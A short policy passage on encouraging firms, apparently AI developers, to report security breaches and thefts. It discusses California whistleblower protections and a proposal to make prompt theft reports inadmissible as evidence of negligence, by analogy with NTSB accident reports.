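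Employees often know about weak security long before an auditor or a thief finds it. California's law strengthens protection for employees who report violations, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The law also keeps incident reports out of the state's public records, which spares a firm some embarrassment. A victim's lawyers might still try to obtain the facts in court.

Legislators could go further and bar victims from using a firm's prompt report of a theft as evidence of its negligence. American courts already cannot admit the National Transportation Safety Board's official reports on transport accidents in claims for damages, though victims can still use the underlying facts. Such protection would weaken deterrence less than an amnesty for a government that lost plutonium would, because a developer that reports a theft has still lost the $1 billion of business.
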